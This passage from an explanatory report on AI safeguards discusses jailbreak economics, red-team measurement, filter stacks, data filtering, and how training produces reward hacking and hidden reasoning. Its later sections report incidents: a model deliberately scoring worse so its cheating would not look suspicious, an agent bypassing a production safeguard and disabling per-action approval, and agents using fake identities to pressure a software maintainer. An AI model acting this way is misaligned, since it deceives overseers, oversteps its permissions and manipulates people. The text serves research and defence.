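The product in the first row, which Alotaibi and Ahmed don't use, would be a poor estimate even if the layers were independent. Each separate success rate already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying the rates counts those refusals six times. Companies made a similar mistake after Buncefield when they credited one sensor in several layers. The more careful estimate of 47 per cent was also too optimistic, because the layers interacted once they were assembled.

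Some requests were easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard was in place, and this accounted for 71 per cent of the correlation between the six weaker layers' failures. This is the covariance that Littlewood and Strigini described. Pairs of safeguards failed together no more consistently than two runs of the same attack on the undefended model.

The strong filter's failure rate didn't stay at 3 per cent either. The filter let through 19 per cent against a different kind of attack, which used a thirtieth as many tries.

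The full stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 8 for the model alone. No layer on its own had refused 23 of those 83. A developer could hardly sell such a product and would have to loosen the safeguards, much as operators bypass an interlock that keeps tripping for no reason. The experiment used small, old models, and commercial filters are probably better at recognising harmless requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated it on a model that refused more readily, the six weaker layers again let through more than the estimate, 6.3 per cent against 1.3 per cent.

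McKenzie and colleagues found that a layered defence which withstood existing attacks often failed against one designed with its layers in mind. They built the defence themselves from open models, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for any commercial system. They advise developers to:

- give the same form of refusal after the same delay, whichever layer acted;
- keep the models they use as filters strictly separate from publicly available ones;
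- test the whole stack against attacks designed to get past several layers.

The separation matters because an attacker can study a public model for as long as he likes without risking a ban.

### Layers that differ in kind

Littlewood and Strigini recommended choosing a second layer for its strength where the first is weak. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, provides some evidence that very different kinds of filter can work this way. The test concerned AI agents, which can take actions such as deleting a database. Yang ran 560 actions that a filter should block past 174 fixed text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges. For two of the pairs, counting an escalation to a human as a catch, the results were:

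| Pair | Each misses alone | Both miss if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For the two judges in the table, that is log 0.052 / log 0.105, or about 1.3 layers. Across all the pairs, two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and choosing the second judge from another company hardly helped. The rules plus a judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1 layers.

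Improving one layer didn't necessarily help either. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, counting escalations as misses, but it stopped nothing that three judges together had let through.

Human review adds a different kind of layer, if someone does it. One judge often escalated actions instead of blocking them. Its miss rate was 1.4 per cent if reviewers stopped every escalated action, and 9.8 per cent if they stopped none.

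Yang detected no link between the rules' failures and the judges' but could not establish independence. The rules also missed 53 per cent of the dangerous actions in a set of cases they hadn't been written for. Nobody in the test was trying to get past the rules, but an attacker who knows them can word an action so that none of them matches. Safeguards with a score near 2 may therefore provide less than two layers' worth of protection against that attacker.

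Input and output filters can complement each other because they examine different evidence. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected answers from seven small open models to about 6,000 prompts. Specially trained filters were much better at finding harmful exchanges when they could read the answer as well as the prompt. The seven models also tended to fail on different prompts. At least one model gave a harmful answer to 8.5 per cent of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 3.5 per cent of those, or about 18 prompts.

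All seven models failed on 18 of the prompts, and an attacker with the list would start with those. That is still far more shared failures than we would expect if the models failed independently. Each model failed on at most 8.5 per cent of the prompts, so seven independent models would all fail on the same prompt at most 3 times in 100 million.

#### Removing knowledge from the model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) can run it without filters or account monitoring, so its developer has to build the safeguards into the model.

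O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, combined two safeguards. They filtered out documents that might teach knowledge related to biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents and caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities. They also used circuit-breaking, which alters a finished model so that harmful topics disrupt its internal processing.

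| Attack class | Filtered training data | Circuit-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model on the missing subject | Resisted up to 10,000 training steps | Failed more than ten times sooner |
| Supplying the missing information with the question | Failed | Resisted |

A model with both safeguards defended against both classes of attack, but none of the models withstood an attack that combined them. Circuit-breaking also wore off when someone retrained the model on harmless text, which an ordinary customer might do without bad intent.

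O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on relatively harmless subjects related to biological weapons, and didn't test whether a model could help someone make such a weapon. Their models were small and hadn't been trained as chat assistants. They concede that 10,000 steps is not much retraining, and expect that collecting good material to retrain on would be a bigger obstacle. Filtering also seems to work less well against bad behaviour, such as abusive language, than against specific knowledge.

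Later studies support the method but cast doubt on one explanation of it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins but not at other tasks, and the effect tended to be stronger in larger models. Rathi and Radford removed individual word fragments instead of whole documents. This also worked better at larger scale, according to a summary in *DETER* (2026).

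*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reanalysed the *Deep Ignorance* models. It found that rewriting a model's parameters without changing its answers can change how fast it relearns a subject by enough to reverse the ranking of filtered and unfiltered models. Slow relearning in one test therefore doesn't prove that missing knowledge is what slows an attacker down.

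Two techniques with different names may also work in much the same way. Researchers proposed "unlearning", which tries to delete knowledge from a trained model, as a complement to refusal training, but Goel and colleagues cite a later finding that the two work similarly.

Rathi and Radford suggest in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that when knowledge also has legitimate uses, a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users the full one. The company would then depend on checking who those users are, as chemical distributors do.

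### One strong layer or several weak ones?

Developers who stack safeguards argue that each layer makes an attacker do more work and gives the defence another chance to stop the attack. A layer that fails may still raise an alarm, and developers don't have to rely entirely on one safeguard that could have an unknown flaw. Critics reply that someone who can beat one weak safeguard can often beat several, so the money would be better spent on a single strong one. They add that a system with more parts is harder to analyse. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) describe the extreme case in which all the techniques fail under the same conditions, so stacking them gives no additional protection.

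Suppose a developer can afford either three weak layers, each of which lets through one attack variant in 50, or one strong layer that lets through one in 5,000. The average number of attempts an attacker needs depends on how the weak layers fail:

| Weak layers | Attempts against three weak layers | Attempts against one strong layer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, and the attacker can't tell which one acted | 125,000 | 5,000 |
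| Independent, but the attacker can defeat them one at a time | 150 | 5,000 |
| The same variants beat all three | 50 | 5,000 |

The developers are right about the case in the first row, and the critics are right about the cases in the other two. Hiding which layer acted helps only in the second row's case.

Account monitoring narrows the gap in the second row. If the developer bans users after 20 attempts, an attacker who can defeat the weak layers one at a time has about a 0.7 per cent chance of getting through all three before the ban, compared with 0.4 per cent against the strong layer. If the weak layers share a weakness, the attacker's chance is 33 per cent, so a ban is a poor substitute for layers that differ. These figures also assume that a banned user can't open a new account and continue where he stopped.

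The critics' case depends on the strong layer being as strong as it looks. Alotaibi and Ahmed's best filter would have seemed an obvious choice until they tried a second kind of attack. A developer who can't be sure they tested the right attacks has good reason to add a different kind of layer, even a weaker one.

The choice also depends on who the developer most needs to stop. Many people who misuse a model for petty fraud may give up after a few refusals, so several modest layers can prevent much of that harm. But a single capable and patient attacker could use a model's help to build a weapon that kills thousands, and a layer that stops only less capable or less patient attackers does little to reduce that danger.

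## How is the strength of AI safeguards measured in attacker effort?

Testers often run a fixed set of attacks against a model and report the share that succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets help with a chemical weapon. In reports from November 2026, it was 5.7 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and about a quarter of that, 1.4 per cent, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of getting this help from Gemini 4 Neon within 12 attempts and from GPT-6.2 Astra within 50.

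Success rates without any attack are even less informative. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) put 360 harmful requests to four models, ten times each, without disguising them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each gave real help with only one of the 360. But when the testers tried jailbreaks, they found 249 universal ones against Gemini and none against GPT-5.6 Sol.

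Testing with a fixed set of attacks also rewards developers for blocking those attacks. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on the two models. Attacks that only disguised the request in a fixed way almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies.

Fixed tests are still useful for detecting models that refuse too much. A model that refused every request would be very hard to jailbreak but useless, so the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores models on answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones.

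### What an effort figure has to specify

Some testers instead measure how much work it takes to find a jailbreak, much as makers of safes measure how long a safe resists a given set of tools. The result means little unless the tester reports who attacked, what access they had, how long they spent, and what counted as a jailbreak.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) focuses on novices who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It proposes that a developer test its safeguards with a red team, people paid to attack a system so that its owner can fix it. Red-teamers should be better at getting past safeguards than the average novice, so the hours they take should underestimate the hours a novice would need.

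Access matters because a user who can open a new account after every ban will get further than one who can't. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can attack it without any account.

Testers also differ in how they define a break. Clymer and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it turns any question into an input that gets the answer an unprotected model would give. Timm and colleagues require success on at least 75 per cent of the harmful requests in one subject area. The same model seems stronger under the stricter definition, so figures from different testers are hard to compare. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a common scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) says the scale would grade a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

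### A price for each model

Timm and colleagues, most of them at FAR.AI, measured effort in dollars. They collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. These components can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose 500 more.

They first tried all 1,500 attacks on eight harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Attacks that worked on at least half the requests in an area went on to 24 new ones, and those that passed again went on to the full 72. This saved money, because most attacks failed the first and cheapest stage. In July 2026 the results were:

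| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The attacker's skill greatly affected how often attacks worked. Against Grok, 6 per cent of the random attacks succeeded, compared with 77 per cent of the expert's, even though the expert had not tailored those attacks to any particular model.

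The dollar figures are better for ranking models than for estimating what an attack would cost. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and they depend on what each developer charges per query, so a price cut would make a model look easier to break even if its safeguards stayed the same. Timm and colleagues also estimated that an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and wants to be sure it is reliable would spend between $102 and $206 for Grok and between $307 and $581 for Gemini, depending on the area.

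Those ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak of either model. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every area, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in biology, even with the expert's help.

The figure of more than $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all possible attacks would work. If there are 100 million possible attacks, up to about 300,000 could still work.

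The grading may also have missed some jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues used automated graders, which missed 24 per cent of the successes that human graders found in a sample. If the automated graders missed successes at the same rate throughout, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98 per cent of requests to score 75 per cent. But nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, so some of the counted jailbreaks may have been of little use to a real attacker.

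The biggest gap in the test is that it left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Other testers had also recently jailbroken both models that held. Penligent, a security company, cites OpenAI's account that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the attacks that the Institute reported. The AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted access to Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cyber jailbreak and lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. It describes the problem as fixed. FAR.AI ran its tests in mid-July. Its results show that these two models resisted simple attacks that their competitors did not, but they don't show how long the models would resist a skilled attacker who learns from failures.

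### How many hours do experts need?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the Institute's experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. They also timed how long it took to get answers to requests about biological misuse from two models released six months apart. The earlier model took 10 minutes because a publicly known weakness still worked. The later one required a new jailbreak and more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort.

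The length of one search is a poor estimate of the average. If breaks come at a steady rate, a search that ends after seven hours is consistent with an average from about 2 to 280 hours, and one that ends after 10 minutes is consistent with an average from about 3 minutes to 6.6 hours. If each of the Institute's figures comes from one search, these ranges overlap slightly, and the factor of 40 could be far off. The experts also had to invent something new for the later model, which is stronger evidence that it was harder to break.

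Biology is also one of the areas developers defend best. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a speaker said it took about five hours to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and the Institute reports that other kinds of harmful request often take much less time. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The Institute attributes most of the improvement to the money and work developers put into safeguards.

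In 2026 the Institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking the final version. We can't tell whether safeguards have improved by comparing this result with the earlier seven-hour one, because the earlier test concerned biology and this one concerned cyberattacks.

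Developers tend to report how much testing they did. In the GPT-5.6 system card, which describes the model's safety testing, OpenAI reports that it used more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one chip for 80 years. Human experts and outside testers also attacked the model. Anthropic's researchers put "thousands of hours of red teaming" in the title of a 2025 paper on their filters.

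Such totals show that a developer took the problem seriously. To judge the safeguards, a reader also needs to know how many breaks the testers found and when. The Institute's experts broke GPT-5.6 within hours in some rounds, so even a huge amount of machine time is little evidence of what a skilled person can do. OpenAI also fixed jailbreaks as testers reported them, so many of the hours went into attacking earlier versions, and only the hours after the last fix tested the version that customers use.

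### What 3,000 hours without a break would prove

Suppose a red team attacks the finished version of a system for 3,000 hours and finds no universal jailbreak. If breaks come at a steady rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none is

e^(−3,000λ).

This equals 5 per cent when 3,000λ is about 3, which makes λ about 0.001, or one break per 1,000 hours. If the true rate were higher, the team would have found at least one break more than 95 per cent of the time. The developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher.

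The true rate could be far below the bound or close to it. If it is close, one attacker who worked for 100 hours would have about a 10 per cent chance of success, and 1,000 people who each tried for 10 hours would find ten jailbreaks between them on average. A popular model may attract that much effort soon after its release.

The bound applies only to attackers like those the developer hired, and what it covers depends on how they divided the hours. If 300 people worked for 10 hours each, the test doesn't show what someone might find in their 500th hour, because attackers learn as they go. Having three people work for 1,000 hours each tests persistence better, but the result depends heavily on their individual talents.

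Automation and sharing change the result much more. With the rate at its upper bound, an attacker who has 10 hours has these chances:

| Attacker | Equivalent expert hours | Chance of a break |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 10 | 1% |
| A program that does the work of 100 experts | 1,000 | 63% |
| Anyone with a published jailbreak that still works | None needed | Close to 100% |

The second row assumes that the program searches the way the experts do, only faster. If it can find attacks that none of them would have thought of, the 3,000 hours set no upper limit on its chance of success. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a red team without such tools no longer represents the most capable attackers.

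The third row covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI's testers found that a public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked without changes. Attackers with little skill succeeded between 98 and 100 per cent of the time in every area tested.

### From effort to risk

Extra work for attackers matters only if it stops some of them. Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could estimate this effect as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low in a particular setting. They follow the five steps in the Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. The developer defines the misuser and the harm, describes the safeguards, tests them, plans how to keep testing after release, and argues that the evidence is sufficient.

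The test measures how many of a set of harmful requests each red-teamer gets the AI to answer over time. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing account bans separately, because a red team that keeps losing its accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. The developer tells the red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty to their scores. A second team works out how long the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

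The developer then combines this extra time with experts' estimates of how many novices attempt the harm each year, how long they would persist and how likely they are to succeed. For example, suppose ten novices a year try to make a weapon, and those who put in the necessary time have a one-in-five chance of success. With an unprotected model, they need 60 days and make five requests a day. The safeguards add a fifth of a day to each of these 300 requests, or 60 days in total.

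| | Days needed | Novices who would persist that long | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 180 | 4% | 0.08 |
| Model without safeguards | 60 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Model with safeguards | 120 | 10% | 0.20 |

The model adds 0.92 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.12 with them. The safeguards prevent 87 per cent of the added harm because most of these novices give up, even though any of them could get past the safeguards with enough time. The same 60 days would do little to stop a well-funded group whose members are willing to work for a year.

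The result depends on estimates of how long would-be mass murderers persist, and nobody has good data on that. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also admit that some of its assumptions are false, though they believe a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values.

#### Can patches keep up?

If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, attackers no longer need the extra 60 days, and the expected number of attacks rises back towards one a year. The rise is delayed because a novice still needs two months of help. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit after safeguards failed completely, so a developer who could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would act in time.

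To do this, the developer has to find out about the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues propose continuous red-teaming, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and buying jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay. Their simulation assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't encourage more people to attempt an attack, which seems optimistic if news of the jailbreak spreads widely.

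Suppose a new jailbreak appears on average 60 days after the previous one is closed. If the developer takes 10 days to find and close each one, the system is vulnerable for 10 days in every 70, or 14 per cent of the time. If it takes 30 days, the system is vulnerable a third of the time. A novice who needs 60 days of help can't get it in a 10-day period, unless he also finds later jailbreaks and continues where he stopped.

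Someone who needs help for only an afternoon, perhaps to write malicious software, can wait for the next gap in the safeguards. The average share of time that the safeguards work is as misleading here as it was for the interlock that operators bypassed only during start-up. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. This is a serious limitation for cyber misuse, where the Institute has repeatedly found jailbreaks within hours.

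### Sharing, cheaper effort and weaker models

One objection is that an effort figure covers only the first attacker, because others can use a jailbreak once someone publishes it. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, criminals already use jailbreaks, and Russian criminals have used them for cyberattacks. But a shared jailbreak is also easier for the developer to find and fix, provided the model runs on the developer's own computers and someone there is looking for jailbreaks. DeepSeek's developers apparently left a public jailbreak unfixed from one model to the next.

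Developers should report how quickly they fix jailbreaks, as well as how long it takes to find them. A system that takes seven hours to break and a day to fix may be safer than one that takes 70 hours to break and stays vulnerable for months.

AI also reduces the effort an attack takes, and each new model may be better at attacking than the last. Developers can automate the search for weaknesses too and find them first, as OpenAI tried to do with its 700,000 hours of computing. They can see inside their own systems and search before release, but they have to fix almost every weakness, while an attacker needs only one. Developers have to repeat the test whenever attackers get better tools, whichever side gains more from automation.

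The hardest objection to answer is that attackers can switch to another model. If Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 were equally useful for making a weapon, making Fable ten times harder to break would protect nobody, because the attacker could break Grok for $58. FAR.AI makes this point in its announcement and adds that the models' collective security depends on the weakest ones attackers can access. Trying several models raises an attacker's risk of detection, but only if the developers monitor for it and someone acts on what they see.

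Open-weight models are even harder to protect because anyone can run them without filters. The UK AI Security Institute reports that users can also cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and that developers can't patch copies already downloaded. The Institute found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

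Safeguards on the most capable models can still delay misuse, because attackers who move to a weaker model get less help. The Institute calls this delay an adaptation buffer. Defenders can use it to fix software that new models can break into, or to prepare for other kinds of attack. If open-weight models keep lagging the most capable models by the same amount of time, the buffer for cyberattacks is about four to seven months. That is enough time to patch many computer systems but probably too little to build a vaccine factory.

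Displacement also creates a loophole in the safety case. In the invented example, an unprotected model raised the number of successful attacks from 0.08 to 1 a year. If a rival already offers an equally capable unprotected model, a second developer can truthfully say that releasing another adds almost no risk. Once both models are available, the rival can say the same about its own. There is still one attack a year, and neither developer can prevent it by safeguarding only its own model.

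A standard that applies to every developer would close this loophole, at least for models that run on developers' own computers. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard: a model should resist well-known jailbreaks and simple combinations of them. Timm and colleagues stress that a model that meets it isn't necessarily secure. But they based the standard on defences that some companies already use, so other developers can hardly claim that it's impossible to meet.

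## Is a misaligned AI system a strategic hazard?

A misaligned AI system is a strategic hazard only if its behaviour depends on the safeguards around it. Training can create this dependence by favouring behaviour that a check happens to miss, without the system intending anything. The system can also represent its overseers, work out what they check, and act to mislead them. If a model simply makes mistakes, its behaviour does not depend on the safeguards. All three cases may look the same in an incident log, but they affect the independence of the protection layers differently.

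### Errors that ignore the safeguards

An AI agent might delete the wrong database because it misread a file name. Adding a filter or a human reviewer doesn't make that mistake more common or change its form, so the miss rates developers measure in tests should roughly hold in use if the agent's tasks stay similar.

The layers may still fail together, as Yang's AI judges did when nobody was trying to get past them. But a developer can measure this overlap in failures and allow for it, as an engineer allows for a shared pressure sensor. Relying on the layers doesn't increase the overlap.

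### Behaviour that training selects

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the model passes a programming test by tampering with it and the grader doesn't detect this, training will reinforce the tampering. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking. Training can produce reward hacking without the model planning to deceive anyone, much as natural selection produces drug resistance in bacteria.

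*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's share = covariance(reward, trait) / mean reward.

Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers have some trait and earn an average reward of 0.6, while the rest earn 0.5. The mean reward is 0.52 and the covariance between the trait and reward is 0.016, so one round of selection raises the trait's share by about 3 percentage points. If the rewards stay the same, the share reaches 61 per cent after ten rounds. The trait can spread even if it only occurs alongside whatever causes the higher reward. In a small simulated model, traits correlated with reward spread as the equation predicts, but a trait that never appears can't spread, however well it would have scored.

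Selection can also make independent checks dependent. Suppose a model takes 1,000 shortcuts and two independent checks each miss 10 per cent of them, so that 10 get past both. The developer then trains against every shortcut that either check catches, which makes those shortcuts a tenth as common. Of the 990 caught, 99 remain, along with the 10 that both checks missed. The checks themselves haven't changed, but each now misses 17 per cent of the remaining shortcuts. If they were still independent, about 3 per cent would get past both, but 9 per cent do.

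So far the training has done no harm, because the same 10 shortcuts get through as before. The danger is that the model learns more shortcuts that neither check catches. If a tenth of the 891 suppressed shortcuts turned into this kind, about 99 would get through instead of 10.

#### Google's training accident

Something like this happened by accident at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the reasoning the model writes before answering. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. Terms related to hacking appeared 61 per cent less often in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

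If the 26 per cent applies to the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by how often it openly discussed its hacks would have thought it was improving.

This was one small run, not part of any production model, and Google inferred the hacks from features of the solutions. But in a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty was probably the cause. These results could have occurred without the model intending to hide anything.

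*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that penalising bad reasoning can improve a model when training pressure is low, but that under enough pressure models learn to hide their intent. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi concludes that developers should never train on the evidence they use to detect misbehaviour.

Even that rule may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tested a common penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Models trained with it learned to hack while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Plausibly, the original model wrote honest-sounding reasoning and the penalty preserved that style. If so, the developers made the model's reasoning less useful for detecting hacking, even though they didn't train against that check.

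### Models that follow the grader

A model may learn to work out what the grader rewards and provide it, which is more general than learning a particular shortcut. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

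A model whose goal is to please its users will behave the same as one whose goal is to please the grader, as long as the same behaviour pleases both. Højmark and colleagues told the two apart by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. They avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because models may recognise such a statement as a test.

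Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. Højmark and colleagues compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from the same training run:

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
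| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

They also used harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices changed much less in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and European law, so they hadn't just become more obedient to everyone. The shift toward the grader was weaker and less certain on two of the four main sets of tasks. The o3 versions had no safety training, so these results aren't failure rates for the model OpenAI released.

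A model's belief about whether it is being graded can be a common cause of failure across a stack of safeguards. Suppose a developer runs five tests, each of which would expose a badly behaved model half the time. If the tests fail independently, such a model passes all five about 3 per cent of the time. But if a reward-seeking model has a 90 per cent chance of recognising the whole set as graded and behaving well throughout, it passes all five at least 90 per cent of the time, and a sixth test of the same sort would hardly help.

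Developers often deal with a narrow shortcut by training on more varied tasks, where it no longer works. That may encourage reward-seeking. If 1,000 rounds of training are split evenly among ten kinds of task, training can reinforce a trick that suits only one kind in 100 rounds. With 1,000 kinds of task, it can reinforce that trick in only one round. In both cases, working out what the grader will reward can earn reward in all 1,000 rounds.

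*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) treats this mathematically by breaking the change in a trait's frequency into separate training pressures. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Similarly, in an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. A toy model can't establish how much variety this would take in a commercial model.

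Reward-seeking lies between blind selection and deliberate deception. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding retraining. Their test can't distinguish the two. The difference matters most when oversight ends, because the second model then no longer has a reason to behave well.

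### Is there evidence of deliberate deception?

OpenAI found that its models reason more about oversight as training progresses, including in games and ordinary capability tests. The company notes that this reasoning is harmless in itself, but that a model needs it to get around safeguards.

A few cases go further. In one, described in an Anthropic report cited by Højmark and colleagues, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model had considered a possible reviewer and chosen an answer to mislead them. This is a single episode, and the model's apparent aim was to get away with cheating.

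The evidence on GPT-6 Astra is mixed. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, one simulation of 54,218 tasks produced 34 serious flags for Astra, about one in every 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. But in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which insert malicious code into software that other people rely on. Both results can be true, because one kind of misbehaviour can become more common even as the total falls.

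In one of the 34 flagged cases, Astra changed a script to bypass a production safeguard, and in another it switched off the approval required for each action. These cases resemble the bypassed interlocks at Bayer, where operators were also trying to get the job done.

In July 2026, some models acted outside a simulation during cyber testing by the AI Security Institute. The Institute's technical paper, quoted by the software developer Willison, reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two cyber challenges. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept its code. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents created fake identities to put pressure on the maintainer. A maintainer's review is a layer of protection, and fake identities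 vouching for the code would make it seem to have more support than it did. The attempts failed, and the Institute isn't sure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

The evidence above does not establish that current models have lasting hidden aims. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes today's misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like a drive to score well in training and tests. Most of the cases above fit that description, and they show that models can already take account of a safeguard and act to get past it when it prevents them from scoring well.

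How dangerous a misaligned AI system is depends on what it can do. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

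Limited capability protects people from an AI system much as a small stock of chemicals protects people near a chemical plant. Plant operators can keep their stock small, but AI developers are working to make their models more capable. Each improvement weakens this protection and may also make the other safeguards easier to defeat.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai asked whether the techniques that developers use to align AI systems would fail under the same conditions. They chose seven:

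- human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer;
- AI feedback, in which another model does the rating, guided by written principles;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that it will learn the intention and not the supervisor's mistakes;
- debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge;
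- representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty;
- iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs and trains a stronger one on the combined results;
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

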